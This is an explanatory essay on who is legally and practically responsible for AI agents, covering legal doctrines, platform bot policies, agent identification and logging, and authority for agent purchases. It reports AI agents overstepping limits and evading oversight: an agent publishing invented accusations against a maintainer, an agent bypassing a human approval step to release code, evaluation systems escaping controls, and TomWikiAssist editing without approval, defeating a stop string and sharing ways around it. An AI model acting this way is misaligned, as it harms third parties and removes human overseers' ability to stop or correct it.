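# Who answers for an AI agent: operator responsibility for stated limits, upkeep and honest description

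## Operators, agents and the ways a person can be held responsible

Operator responsibility is the extent to which the person or organisation that sets an AI agent running must answer for what it does. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions over several steps towards a goal a person has set. People and companies use agents to write code, buy goods, book travel and answer customers. Much of this use is external deployment, in which the agent acts on people, platforms or systems that its operator does not control.

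A case from February 2026 raises most of the difficulties. An agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a free Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's volunteer maintainers, closed the request because the project wants every code change to have a human behind it who understands it. According to Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), the agent then searched the web for information about him and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact. Some days later, the operator came forward anonymously in a statement that Shambaugh quoted in a follow-up post on the same blog. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, had usually answered its questions with replies like "you respond, dont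 ask me", and had not read the attack before it was published.

Shambaugh wrote that, in theory, whoever deployed the agent is responsible for that post. But the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, lists the deployer as unknown, and the operator is not the only one who might be responsible. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that anyone can install at home, and the operator switched it between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything it was doing. The operator also claimed not to know why the agent wrote what it did.

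### The people around an agent

*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) reviewed 21 peer-reviewed papers and found no generally accepted definition of an agent. More than twenty members of Singapore's legal community reached the same view in *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Still, the working descriptions overlap well enough to use. *Governing AI Agents* (2026), by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, describes agents as systems that can plan and carry out complex tasks with only limited human involvement. That description includes MJ Rathbun but excludes a chatbot that only writes text.

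The operator is the person or organisation that sets an agent running, chooses its task and limits, and can stop it. The developer is the company that trains the underlying model or builds the agent product that the operator uses. A user is anyone who gives the agent a request, and a third party is someone the agent affects who neither runs it nor has a contract covering it. One person can hold several of these roles. A shop that puts an agent on its website is the operator, and its customers are users. The person behind MJ Rathbun was both operator and user, and Shambaugh was the third party. A developer can also be an operator, as OpenAI was when it ran its own cybersecurity evaluations. In July 2026, it disclosed that AI systems in those evaluations had evaded technical controls and compromised outside systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face (Chesterman, 2026, *They can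 book trips and manage work projects*).

Other writers use the same words differently. In the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, "deployer" excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a hobbyist running an agent at home may fall outside the category. IMDA reserves "deployer" for enterprises that use agents for their own purposes. Its working group considered calling a consumer a deployer because she set her assistant's goals and constraints, but kept her as a "user". Anthropic uses "operator" for a business that builds a product on its Claude models. OpenAI released an agent named Operator in January 2025. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay that classifies agents by the user's role, uses "operator" for the user of the least autonomous kind, who stays in charge at every moment.

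Here, an operator is anyone who fits the definition above, at work or at home. The role can be split. When someone uses a company's ready-made assistant, they choose the task, but the company sets many of the limits and may be able to switch the service off. Someone who installs OpenClaw on a private computer fills nearly all of the role alone.

### Accountability and liability

Accountability means having to explain what happened and put it right, while liability means having to pay for it or be punished. MJ Rathbun's operator took a little accountability by giving an explanation, sharing a copy of the agent's configuration and, after Shambaugh asked for a shutdown, stopping the agent from posting. But the operator stayed anonymous and so avoided liability, because a claimant cannot easily sue an unnamed person. There can also be liability without accountability, as when a company settles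 a claim and never explains anything.

The agent itself cannot be held responsible in either way. Riedl and Desai (2025) point out in *AI Agents and the Law* that the law disciplines human agents with financial and even criminal penalties, which have no counterpart for software. According to Kolt, liability serves to compensate the people harmed and to make those who build and run agents more careful. Both purposes require a person or company that can be held liable.

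### The legal routes

Contract is the most convenient route for those who have one, because the parties can divide the risks before anything goes wrong. IMDA gives the example of a company whose agents buy goods all week while staff review the purchases only once a week. The company can write into its contracts a right to reverse any purchase within the week. But ordinarily only the parties to a contract can enforce it, a rule called privity, and Shambaugh had no agreement with MJ Rathbun's operator. Customers do have a contract, but the stronger side may write terms that make the customer answer for whatever the agent does. Statutes such as Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act limit some of these terms.

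Agency law deals with people who act for others. A principal authorises a human agent to deal with third parties, and what the agent agrees within that authority binds the principal. Authority may be explicit, or implied by what the task reasonably needs. It may also be apparent, meaning that outsiders reasonably infer it from what the principal says or does, even if the principal never granted it. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent who must send a document overnight for at most $100. Choosing a $95 courier over the $75 post is probably within the agent's authority, but spending $150 may leave the agent owing the principal $50.

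Software cannot owe anyone $50. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative 2006 summary of American agency law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, though it limits this to "at present". Kolt describes a long disagreement among scholars about whether this is right. If a program is an instrument, the operator acts through it, and it is hard to say that the program exceeded its authority, because it never had any.

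Strangers to any contract will mostly turn to negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care that the defendant owed to the person harmed. According to IMDA, the elements are broadly the same across common-law countries:

- Duty of care: the defendant owed the claimant reasonable care. Singapore's courts ask whether harm was foreseeable, whether the relationship between the two was close enough, and whether any reason of policy counts against a duty.
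- Breach: the defendant fell below the standard of care that the situation required.
- Causation: the breach caused the claimant's loss.
- Remoteness: the loss was of a type that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen.
- Proof of loss: the claimant can show the loss and put a figure on it.

Courts generally ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable and disregard the exact way it came about. A company that runs a trading agent can certainly foresee the agent causing financial loss, even if it never imagines the agent stealing from other people's accounts. IMDA's group thought existing law might therefore cover much of agents' surprising behaviour, but conceded that a type of harm can be hard to distinguish from a method of causing it.

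Vicarious liability makes one party, typically an employer, pay for wrongs that another commits while acting for it. The employer can be liable without having been careless, but someone must have committed a wrong. A program is not a legal person, so the doctrine applies to AI agents only by analogy. Kolt looks to the Restatement's rules on when a principal answers for an agent's wrongs. A principal is liable for conduct that fell within the agent's actual authority or that the principal later ratified, and also for harm caused by the principal's own carelessness in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling the agent. The carelessness rule is far easier to apply to software because it depends on human fault. Copying agency law wholesale would still be a mistake. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Matthew Oliver, who warns that if liability depends on how much control a principal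 exercises, operators can escape it by exercising none. An operator would then gain a legal advantage by instructing its agent not to ask before responding.

Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness. In the 1868 case *Rylands v Fletcher*, English judges applied it to a landowner whose reservoir burst and flooded a neighbour's mine. Some of the Singapore group likened an agent's unexpected behaviour to the escape of the water, but others were reluctant to class agents as dangerous things. Product liability, which covers harm from defective goods, is a related modern doctrine.

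Deception law covers false or misleading statements, through consumer-protection statutes and civil claims for misrepresentation. It concerns what someone led others to believe, so it can apply even where the agent worked exactly as intended. IMDA takes the view that technology-neutral statutes, including consumer-protection statutes, still apply to people who act through agents.

### Where agents strain the law

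Most of the Singapore group expected that existing common law, chiefly contract and negligence, could handle many cases. Chesterman, a legal scholar and member of the group, also thinks the law can deal with many of the mistakes agents make, and that the harder questions arise when delegation becomes loss of control. IMDA identifies autonomy, planning and action through tools as three features of agents that matter for liability.

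Autonomy is the degree to which a system runs without a person stepping in between instruction and outcome. If someone approves each step, a court has a human decision to examine, but if nobody checks until the end, it has little more than the original instruction. The court can look to the person who gave that instruction if the agent followed it. If the agent departed from it, the group thought it would be difficult to find any human intention behind the act. Still, a person usually chose how much autonomy to allow. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats this as a design decision separate from capability, since a very capable agent can stop for approval before every action and a weak one can run unattended.

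Planning means breaking a goal into smaller tasks, choosing among ways of doing them, and trying another way when one fails. Trying another way is what causes the trouble. The group heard of an agent that had fixed a bug in a company's code and needed the head of engineering to approve the release. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a way around the approval step and released the fix.

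Older cases about software offer only partial help here. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a technical fault led trading programs to exchange cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. Singapore's Court of Appeal held the trades binding, and it assessed what one side had known by looking at the programmer's state of mind when he wrote the program. Those programs were deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always gave the same outputs. An agent built on a language model may act in a way that no programmer or user contemplated, and a court can then learn very little from the programmer's state of mind.

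Tools can turn a model's bad output into an action. A tool is software that the model can call to search the web, change a database or make a payment. Kolt contrasts a chatbot, which can explain how to run a phishing campaign, with an agent, which can run one. Tools also bring in more companies. The model, the tools, the platform and the instructions may each come from a different source, and each source can blame the rest, which Kolt discusses under its established name, the "many hands" problem. A claimant in negligence has to show whose breach caused the loss, often without access to the defendants' code. The Singapore group disagreed about how serious this is. Some members thought courts could manage with familiar legal approaches such as shared fault, while others thought the problems of proof were different in kind.

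### Blaming nobody, or blaming the nearest person

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that the makers and operators of machines that learn cannot, in principle, predict what those machines will do, and so cannot fairly be held responsible or liable for it. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody is responsible.

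Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied several well-known accidents with automated systems and warned of the opposite error. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. In her account, a human with little control over an automated system can absorb the blame in the same way, which protects the technology's reputation.

Both dangers are real, but they threaten different people. Matthias's argument depends on operators being unable to predict what a machine will do. Some of the Singapore group replied that everyone now knows agents do unplanned things, so anyone who runs one has foreseen that risk and accepted it. This seems too harsh on a consumer, who cannot retrain the model or watch it all the time, and who may be responsible for everything it does under the terms of use. Her position is very close to what Elish describes. There is much less reason to sympathize with MJ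 Rathbun's operator, who could have reviewed posts before publication and who left the agent running for six days after the attack.

Control is therefore a better guide to responsibility than prediction. Kolt similarly proposes asking who could have prevented the harm and who has the means to remedy it. Control gives an operator three duties: to keep the agent within its stated limits, to maintain it, and to describe it truthfully.

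Stated limits are what the operator has told the agent or others that the agent may and may not do. For MJ Rathbun, these were in a plain-English file whose one firm rule was not to be obnoxious or leak private information. A technical limit is one that permissions or software enforce. The operator did set one up, an isolated virtual machine, but it protected the operator's own data, not strangers. Maintenance was also poor. The agent could edit the file that defined its character, and the operator could not say when the line telling it not to "stand down" had appeared or changed.

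Truthful description includes whether a human or software is acting, how much human review there is, and on whose behalf the work is done. Even with the operator's statement, Shambaugh could only guess how far a human had been involved. He gave a 75% chance that the agent had acted on its own, 20% that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and 5% that there had never been an agent.

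## How platforms and records tie an agent to its operator

All three duties fall on a person, so someone has to identify that person first. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, ruled that a person, not the AI agent, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking law. Mike Masnick (2026) writes on the technology blog Techdirt that the challenging part is working out which person. Until someone does, no one can enforce a rule that makes operators repair damage or pay for it. Such a rule also deters very little, because an operator who expects to stay unknown can ignore it.

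When nobody has kept records, people have to infer an agent's operator from the traces it leaves. Reuters had documented thousands of agents, apparently OpenAI's, using a wiki as a message board to trade answers on a timed test. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), an independent German researcher named Jonas Wiedermann-Möller gave the data to his own agent and told it to search for identifying patterns, such as recurring odd names and phrases. Within hours he was sharing more sites. A group he belongs to says it has now traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Such clues can link posts to one another and perhaps to a company, but they can't show who gave an agent its task. A claimant with only a "likely" match would struggle in court.

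A dependable link between agent and operator has six parts:

- Registration gives the agent an account of its own that others can recognise as automated.
- An identity check ties that account to a person or organisation. It may ask only for the person's own account on the same site, or it may ask for a legal name and documents.
- Task approval puts on record what the agent is there to do, so that others can tell when it is doing something else.
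- An activity log shows what the agent did, when, and on whose instructions.
- A contact point gives people somewhere to complain and someone who will answer.
- A sanction gives the operator a reason to keep up the rest.

A site needs both a record of who runs an agent and a log of what the agent does. The operator can deny everything if there is no log, and volunteers have to clear up the damage themselves if the site can't identify the operator, even when the log shows exactly what happened.

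### How Wikipedia licenses bots

English Wikipedia wrote its bot policy for fairly simple programs, such as those that archive old discussions or remove deleted categories. But the policy covers all six parts and is the most complete working example of a rule on operator responsibility.

Someone who wants to run a bot opens a separate account for it, usually with "Bot" at the end of the name. The bot's user page must prominently identify the operator's account. It must also describe the bot's tasks, whether a human assists it, and how often and how fast it runs. The operator then files a public request that states precisely what the bot will do and links to discussions in which other editors supported the idea. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, made up of technically experienced volunteers approved by the community, typically allows a short trial. During the trial, the operator reviews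 the bot's edits and repairs its mistakes. If the trial goes well, the group approves the task, and an editor with the power to grant account rights marks the account as a bot.

Approval covers a specific task. A bot with permission to archive one project's discussions may change the age at which it archives threads without new approval, but its operator should probably file a new request before it touches another project's pages. The policy quotes an editor called Headbomb, who compares approval to a driving licence. Driving without one gets you into trouble even if you drive well, and having one doesn't entitle you to run people over. Under this system, the operator writes a public statement of what the agent is allowed to do, and other people accept it before the agent starts. Courts rarely have such a statement when an agent goes wrong.

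Operators must also deal with enquiries about their bots "cordially, promptly, and appropriately" on Wikipedia itself. Email and outside sites may supplement this contact but can't replace it, partly because email can reveal who someone is. An operator who can't be sure of replying must at least arrange for other editors to do it. Operators should not use the bot's account to respond to messages about the bot. By contrast, MJ Rathbun's operator told the agent to respond to comments and stop asking.

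The duty to repair under Wikipedia's bot policy is stricter than negligence. Operators must repair any damage caused by a bot that works incorrectly, even if they were careful or the fault was surprising. This resembles strict liability, except that the operator owes work rather than money. The duty is bearable because Wikipedia keeps every old version of a page and the policy limits how fast bots can edit. Without explicit approval, the accepted maximum is twenty edits a minute, and bots on trial must run slowly enough for people to review what they do. Many bots also have a stop button that other editors can press. Operators remain fully responsible for a bot's edits even when they let others control it.

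Any Wikipedia administrator may block a bot that runs without approval or breaks the terms of its approval. The Bot Approvals Group can withdraw permission for a task, but it has no authority over the operator as a person, so complaints about the operator's behaviour go through Wikipedia's ordinary dispute resolution.

Under Wikipedia's bot policy, operators should be editors in good standing with experience of the kind of work the bot will do, but they don't have to show identification. An operator with years of edits under one pseudonym has a reputation to lose, and Wikipedia can take it away without going to court. The check has no effect on a newcomer who runs a bot without applying for approval.

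### TomWikiAssist

In the first week of March 2026, a new account called TomWikiAssist started editing Wikipedia articles on AI safety and long-term forecasting, and created several new ones. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* is the fullest report of what followed. Volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. The account soon replied that it was an agent built with Anthropic's Claude and running on OpenClaw, the free software that MJ Rathbun also ran on.

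The agent then added to its user page that "This account is operated by an AI agent" and that it took responsibility for verifying what it added. The page therefore listed the agent as its own operator, where the policy requires a human's account. Nobody had applied for approval either. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) reports that the agent later said this was because the process was slow.

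An editor posted a string of characters that triggers safety features in Claude-based systems, and the agent went silent. Another editor blocked the account.

Less than a week later, the editor who had blocked the agent asked what it had been for, in case it was still running. Blocked accounts can usually still edit their own discussion page. A day later the agent answered at length and included the full name of its supposed human operator. According to The Wikipedian, nobody had asked for the name, although a blog post by the agent complained of questions about who ran it.

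The editors could not tell whether the name was right, because a language model can invent a name as easily as any other detail. If the name was correct, publishing it may have broken Wikipedia's strict rule against revealing people's identities, and if it was false, a public Wikipedia page had blamed someone uninvolved. Ordinary bot registration avoids this problem because the operator makes the request from their own account. This confirms the operator's link to the bot, which an agent's unsupported statement cannot do.

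An editor tried the stop string again, but this time it had no effect. The agent posted a complaint about the editor's conduct, arguing among other things that requests for its operator's identity were an attack on a private individual. In response, editors removed its access to the discussion page. The agent then published a blog post on 12 March accepting that the block was fair but objecting to the questioning. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, it described the stop string and ways around it.

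The editor whom the agent had accused then searched the public history of changes to the agent's code on GitHub and found evidence that the operator had altered the code between the two uses of the stop string. So a person had been attending to the agent while editors were trying to stop it.

A journalist established who that person was. Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial modelling company Covexent, spoke as the operator to the reporter of 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, which broke the story. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) recounts that Jacobs thought Wikipedia was missing important material and that the agent could do a decent job of adding it. He called the ban an overreaction and objected to the editors' efforts to find out who was behind the account. He also said he "might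 have suggested" that the agent write about its experience. The agent had presented its choice of articles as its own, which may be true, since Jacobs had told it to pick subjects it found interesting. But he had sent it to Wikipedia, and under the bot policy he would have been responsible for every edit.

Wikipedia's editors tightened their rules on AI text on 20 March. The earlier guideline only barred people from using language models to write new articles from scratch. The new one also covers additions to existing articles, with narrow exceptions for copyediting and translation. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that editors overwhelmingly supported the change in a discussion among more than 40 of them. The new guideline makes it easier to justify removing an agent's work, but not to find its operator. On 19 March, editors had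 already reported another suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which was editing through residential proxies that disguised the source of its traffic by routing it through other people's home internet connections. It ignored warnings, then shut down, and administrators blocked it.

Some editors doubted that TomWikiAssist was an agent. One replied that they would have to treat a human pretending to be an agent the same way. That is right for blocking, since the bot policy applies to disruptive high-speed editing whether a program or a person does it. An administrator can block an account without knowing what is behind it, but nobody can ask an unknown operator to repair the damage.

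### Responsibility on paper

GitHub's terms have long allowed machine accounts, provided that a human sets up the account, accepts the terms, gives a valid email address and takes responsibility for what the account does. This is much like Wikipedia's rule, but GitHub doesn't require approval or a public link to the operator. Someone with a complaint about a machine account may therefore find nothing on its page that identifies the person responsible.

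When Moltbook opened in January 2026, its terms made each agent responsible for what it posted, which in practice left nobody responsible. Meta announced in March that it was buying the site, and new terms appeared a few days later. According to DigitalToday, relaying a Business Insider report of 16 March, the new terms give AI agents no legal rights and require users to "take full responsibility for AI agents’ actions".

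The new allocation of responsibility fits the facts better. Associated Press' *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook* (2026) explains that people create OpenClaw agents and then direct them to join the site. But an operator still needs only an X (formerly Twitter) account to sign up, and that account need not carry a real name. The terms are also a contract between the user and the platform, so because of privity, someone whom an agent defames on Moltbook ordinarily can't enforce them. The terms give Meta a clear answer if anyone tries to hold it responsible, but the victim still has to find the operator and bring a separate claim.

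Libera.Chat, a text chat network popular with free-software projects, mostly keeps agents out. Its rules assume that a language model may at any time take any action that the surrounding software permits, so the network judges an agent by its technical limits and disregards an operator's instructions to behave. Bots also need permission from the people who run a channel before joining it, and staff may ban software that tends to break these rules through poor configuration.

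Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026) records that agents kept arriving despite the policy. Staff might have blamed ignorance, but several people running agents had sent emails suggesting they thought the policy didn't apply to their software. Someone proposed naming OpenClaw and similar programs in the policy as examples. The meeting refused, reasoning that operators and their agents tend to conclude they are exempt if they aren't on such a list. It reaffirmed the ban on software that can "wander" and agreed to clarify its published answers to common questions. Participants also favoured a machine-readable label for bots that send AI-written messages. They postponed that decision to the meeting planned for January 2027, which will reconsider the wider policy. This was partly because they couldn't agree whether to require the label of all bots or only recommend it, and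 a recommendation would be unenforceable.

Discussion forums can also treat the agent as a co-author. The agent may write text and even submit the post, but the main author must be an existing human account whose owner has put real work into the post and vouches for all of it, so readers know whom to question. This rule suits essays better than the hundreds of small actions a coding agent takes in a day, because nobody can honestly vouch for work at that pace. One version of the rule lets an agent post without a human to vouch for it if the agent has little-known information and has thought through why publishing it would substantially improve humanity's prospects. Nobody would answer for a mistake made under that exception.

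### What the records proved about MJ Rathbun

The attack on Scott Shambaugh in February 2026 shows how much public records alone can reveal about who runs an agent. When Shambaugh published his second post on The Shamblog, the agent, MJ Rathbun, was still active on GitHub and no one had claimed it. He wrote that there was "zero traceability" to the person running it. He also couldn't ask an AI company to switch it off, because the software it ran on, OpenClaw, was already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers.

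Shambaugh did have GitHub's record of what the account had done. He wrote in his fourth post on The Shamblog that the code submission, the attack and a later apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity. The agent had researched and written posts of about 1,000 words each, faster than a person could have by hand. Its posts used straight apostrophes, while the operator's later statement used the curly ones that word processors insert, had spelling mistakes and rambled more. All this supported Shambaugh's view that software wrote the attack and a human wrote the statement.

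The operator could send the agent messages throughout those 59 hours, and no outsider has a record of them, so outsiders could not establish what the operator had told it. The operator produced the file that defined the agent's character, and the agent posted a nearly identical copy, but one person could have fabricated both. Someone also created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency token an hour or two after the story began to spread, which raised a possible financial motive, though Shambaugh thought opportunistic strangers had probably created it. For these reasons, he could only give odds on whether the operator had directed the attack.

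Shambaugh argues that whether the operator directed the attack makes little difference to the danger, since people can now produce targeted harassment with little effort either way. He is right about the danger, but the difference matters for the operator's responsibility. Ordering a false attack on a named person is a deliberate wrong, while setting up a combative agent and not watching it is at most careless. The public record of the agent's actions can't show which of these happened. The record of its instructions could, but the operator holds that record and has the strongest interest in changing it.

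Shambaugh also asked GitHub to leave the account in place after the agent stopped, to preserve a public record. A platform may be inclined to delete an offending account, which protects readers but can destroy the only evidence outside the operator's control.

### Identifiers, signatures and logs

In 2024, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed agent identifiers as one of several ways to make agents more visible. An identifier would show websites and other agents that they are dealing with an AI agent, and which one, and could lead to information about the people behind it. Parts of this idea now exist, though they vary a good deal in how much they prove.

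The weakest tie between an agent and its operator is the user-agent string, a line of text that a program sends to a website to identify itself. Anyone can put any text in it. A company can strengthen this tie by publishing the internet addresses its agents use, so that a website can check whether a visitor comes from one of them.

A cryptographic signature is much harder to fake. The company behind the agent creates a pair of matching keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. Its software uses the secret key to sign parts of every request the agent sends. The website looks up the published key and uses it to check the signature. The check fails if the sender lacks the secret key or if someone altered the signed parts on the way. The internet standard HTTP Message Signatures defines this method, and Web Bot Auth adapts it to automated visitors and adds a way for websites to find the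 right key.

A valid signature identifies whoever holds the key, which is usually the company supplying the agent. A shop can learn that a request came from ChatGPT Agent, but not which customer it is shopping for. If something goes wrong, the shop has to ask OpenAI, which can look for the customer's account. A hobbyist running OpenClaw at home has no such company between them and the shop. They could sign with their own key, but this would show only that two visits came from the same unknown person. A website could still block that key or let it build up a good reputation, much as Wikipedia does with pseudonymous accounts.

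Few products went even this far at the end of 2025. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents and, for 21 of them, found no documented practice of disclosing by default, to users or third parties, that the agent is an AI. Seven published both a stable user-agent string and their address ranges. Six used strings resembling those of the Chrome browser, and home or local internet addresses, which made their traffic look human. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. For 16 agents, the researchers found no clear statement about how the agent gains access to websites or whether it obeys robots.txt, a file in which site owners tell automated visitors what to leave alone.

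These figures are based on documentation rather than tests of the agents, so some agents may disclose more than their makers have written down. Companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments. The measures also concern whether a visitor is software and whose software it is, so an agent could do well on all of them without revealing who operates it. The index found that on business platforms, the duty to tell people about the AI generally passes to the customer who deploys the agent, which makes that customer responsible for disclosure as the operator, even if they are unaware of it.

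Developers have a commercial reason not to identify their agents, because a website that can recognise an agent can also block it. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity, an AI search company, because its Comet browser agent did not identify itself. Perplexity maintains that an assistant fetching pages for a user works "just like a human assistant" and so need not follow robots.txt. Hobbyists also have a reason to avoid disclosure, since Wikipedia editors blocked TomWikiAssist soon after it said what it was. If disclosure brings only a ban, operators will learn not to disclose. Wikipedia does give approved bots something in return, as it relaxes some technical limits for them and leaves their edits out of the default list of recent changes. Other platforms could similarly let identified agents work faster or do more than anonymous ones.

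A website can use identification to learn who is visiting, but finding out later who was responsible for a particular act requires a log that links the act to an instruction. Staufer and colleagues found detailed traces of actions and reasoning in 10 of the 30 agents and summaries of the reasoning in six more. Twelve either offered no usage monitoring or only notified users when they hit a limit. The traces are mainly for the user, and third parties have no automatic right to see them.

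Wikipedia's bot policy has a good model for a fuller log in its rules for bots that edit at other people's request. The bot must publicly name the editor who directed the edit, typically in the short note attached to it. It must also have verified that editor by a method that is hard to fake, such as a login or a strong password, and sensitive actions may need something stronger. Each entry then shows the action, the bot and the person who authorised it. If MJ Rathbun had kept such a log, the entry for the attack would have shown either an instruction from the operator or no human approval. An entry without approval would still have been useful to a claimant in negligence, as evidence that the operator had let the agent publish about a real person with nobody checking.

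The log must also be kept where the operator can't quietly edit it. The most useful evidence in the Wikipedia and matplotlib cases came from histories that GitHub kept for its own purposes. An operator's private log is better than nothing, particularly if a court can order its disclosure, but a careful judge would want to know who has had access to it.

### Naming operators without exposing them

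Many people will object to this on privacy grounds, with good reason. An operator whose agent makes a mistake in public may face thousands of angry strangers, even if the mistake harmed few people or none. MJ Rathbun's operator complained of "the mob". Shambaugh had found clues to the operator's location and background but kept them to himself because he thought a witch hunt would do no good. Some operators have stronger reasons for anonymity, such as those who use agents to publish criticism of their government. Routinely naming operators will also sometimes mean naming the wrong person, as could easily have happened with TomWikiAssist.

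The usual reply is to hold the operator's identity in escrow. The platform, or an outside body, checks who the operator is and shows the public only a stable pseudonym. It reveals the name under conditions fixed in advance, such as a court order. Complaints and blocks apply to the pseudonym, and a person with a serious claim can ask a judge for the operator's name.

Wikipedia already does something similar for people who edit without registering. They receive temporary accounts, and only certain users can see the internet addresses behind them. Open Terms Archive's *Wikipedia clarifies rules for accessing and disclosing temporary account IP addresses* reports that those users may use the addresses only to investigate and act against abuse such as vandalism, harassment and spam. An internet address reveals much less than a verified name, and the rule was not written for agents, but it shows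 that a volunteer community can run a system of restricted access. However, people who give up their identity in confidence rely on rules that the holder can later rewrite. The revision that tightened Wikipedia's safeguards on disclosure also dropped wording that had suggested access should be strictly as needed.

Escrow also costs money, because someone must check and guard the documents, and a store of verified names will attract thieves. A small site run by volunteers can hardly take that on, and it may not need to, because most of what Wikipedia asks of operators works without a legal name. A pseudonymous operator can answer questions, undo damage and lose an account. Legal identity becomes necessary when someone wants compensation for harm that can't simply be reverted, such as lost money or a damaged reputation. It would make sense to ask for verified identity where agents can make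 payments or publish to the world, and to accept a reachable pseudonym where agents can only propose changes for human review.

By that test, Shambaugh should have been able to get the operator's name through a court without it becoming public. But it is hard to say who would have held the name. OpenClaw needs no registration, and no single model company saw everything the agent did. GitHub was the only service that carried both the rejected code and the attack, so an identity check would have had to happen there, when the operator opened the account.

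## Promises and statements an agent makes beyond its authority

Even when the operator is known, it may refuse to honour a deal by arguing that the agent had no permission to make it. A contract the agent makes, such as a purchase at too high a price, binds the operator if the operator agreed to it or gave the other side good reason to think it had. The operator can also be liable when the agent only tells a customer something false and the customer relies on it, even if nobody agreed to anything.

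### The $150 printer

Suppose an operator tells an agent to buy a printer for at most $100, and it orders one for $150. If the operator had sent a human assistant, a court would start with actual authority, the permission the operator gave. This would include implied permission to choose a shop and pay for delivery.

The law firm FKKS suggests that a court could find express authority in a user's commands and settings, and implied authority in a habit of letting the agent do similar tasks unattended. So if an operator set a $100 limit but let orders of $110 and $120 pass without complaint, a court might find that the agent had implied authority to go somewhat over it.

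Implied authority is hardest to judge when the instruction gives no spending limit. Riedl and Desai cite a shopping bot that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, including taxes and fees. An instruction to buy groceries probably implies getting the best price, but during a bird flu outbreak even the best price may be absurd, and the agent has to weigh it against going without a staple food. The printer case is easier because the operator named a maximum. The agent exceeded it, so it had no actual authority to spend $150.

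The seller can still rely on apparent authority, which depends on the operator's conduct that was visible to the seller. An agent can't create it just by claiming to have permission. The table shows how the result changes for a human assistant and for an AI agent. Courts could treat the AI agent by analogy with a human agent or as an instrument through which the operator acts.

| What the seller could see | Human assistant | AI agent, by analogy with agency law | AI agent, as the operator's instrument |
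|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's usual account and saved card, but no limit | The operator owes $150 and can claim $50 from the assistant | The operator owes $150 and has nobody to claim from | The operator owes $150 and has nobody to claim from |
| The $100 limit, sent with the order | No sale at $150 | No sale at $150 | Probably no sale, because the seller knew the order was a mistake |
| Only the buyer's own claim to act for the operator | No sale, but the assistant may owe the seller compensation | No sale, and the seller has nobody to claim from | The operator owes $150, if the seller can prove who ran the agent |

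An operator can also lose a good defence after the deal is made. Under the doctrine of ratification, someone who knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorised deal is treated as having authorised it. For example, an operator who keeps the printer after seeing the price will have to pay for it.

### Agency law without a second person

Agency law assumes that the agent is a person. Under the Restatement's definition, which Riedl and Desai quote, an agency relationship exists only if the agent consents to act for the principal and under the principal's control. Software can't consent or owe the principal loyalty. Treating a program as its user's instrument avoids this difficulty, but it leaves no human agent to bear some of the loss.

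A human assistant gives both sides some protection. If the sale binds the operator, the assistant may have to repay the extra $50. If it doesn't, the seller can usually sue the assistant, because someone who claims to act for another person implicitly promises that they have the authority to do so. An AI agent has no money and can make no such promise, so whichever side loses the dispute over authority bears the full cost. Authority therefore matters more for software than for people, although the legal doctrine fits software less well.

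The two approaches to AI agents differ most in the last row of the table, where the seller had only the agent's word. The instrument approach gives the better answer there, because the operator started the agent, chose its task and gave it a means of ordering, while the seller only accepted an order. Under the analogy with agency law, an operator would be safest if it stayed hidden from the seller.

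### Rules written for automated contracts

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, covers part of this problem. It uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or looked at the terms. A program and a person can also form a contract. The operator of the printer agent therefore can't escape the purchase just by proving that nobody checked it.

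Section 10 deals mostly with errors made by people other than the operator. An individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's program can cancel the transaction if the program gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The individual must promptly report the mistake, return what they received or follow reasonable instructions for dealing with it, and not have benefited from what they received. This rule helps a shopper who types 11 instead of 1 on a website with no confirmation page, but not an operator whose own agent chose the wrong printer. Another rule covers changes or errors in transmission. It protects a party that followed an agreed checking procedure if the other side did not follow it and would have caught the problem by doing so. The ordinary law of mistake and the parties' contract govern anything else.

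The newer international text, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, deals directly with unexpected behaviour. UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, adopted it in July 2024 and later published it with an official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). A model law has force only in countries that enact it. This one covers both deterministic and non-deterministic systems and treats them all as tools without a will of their own.

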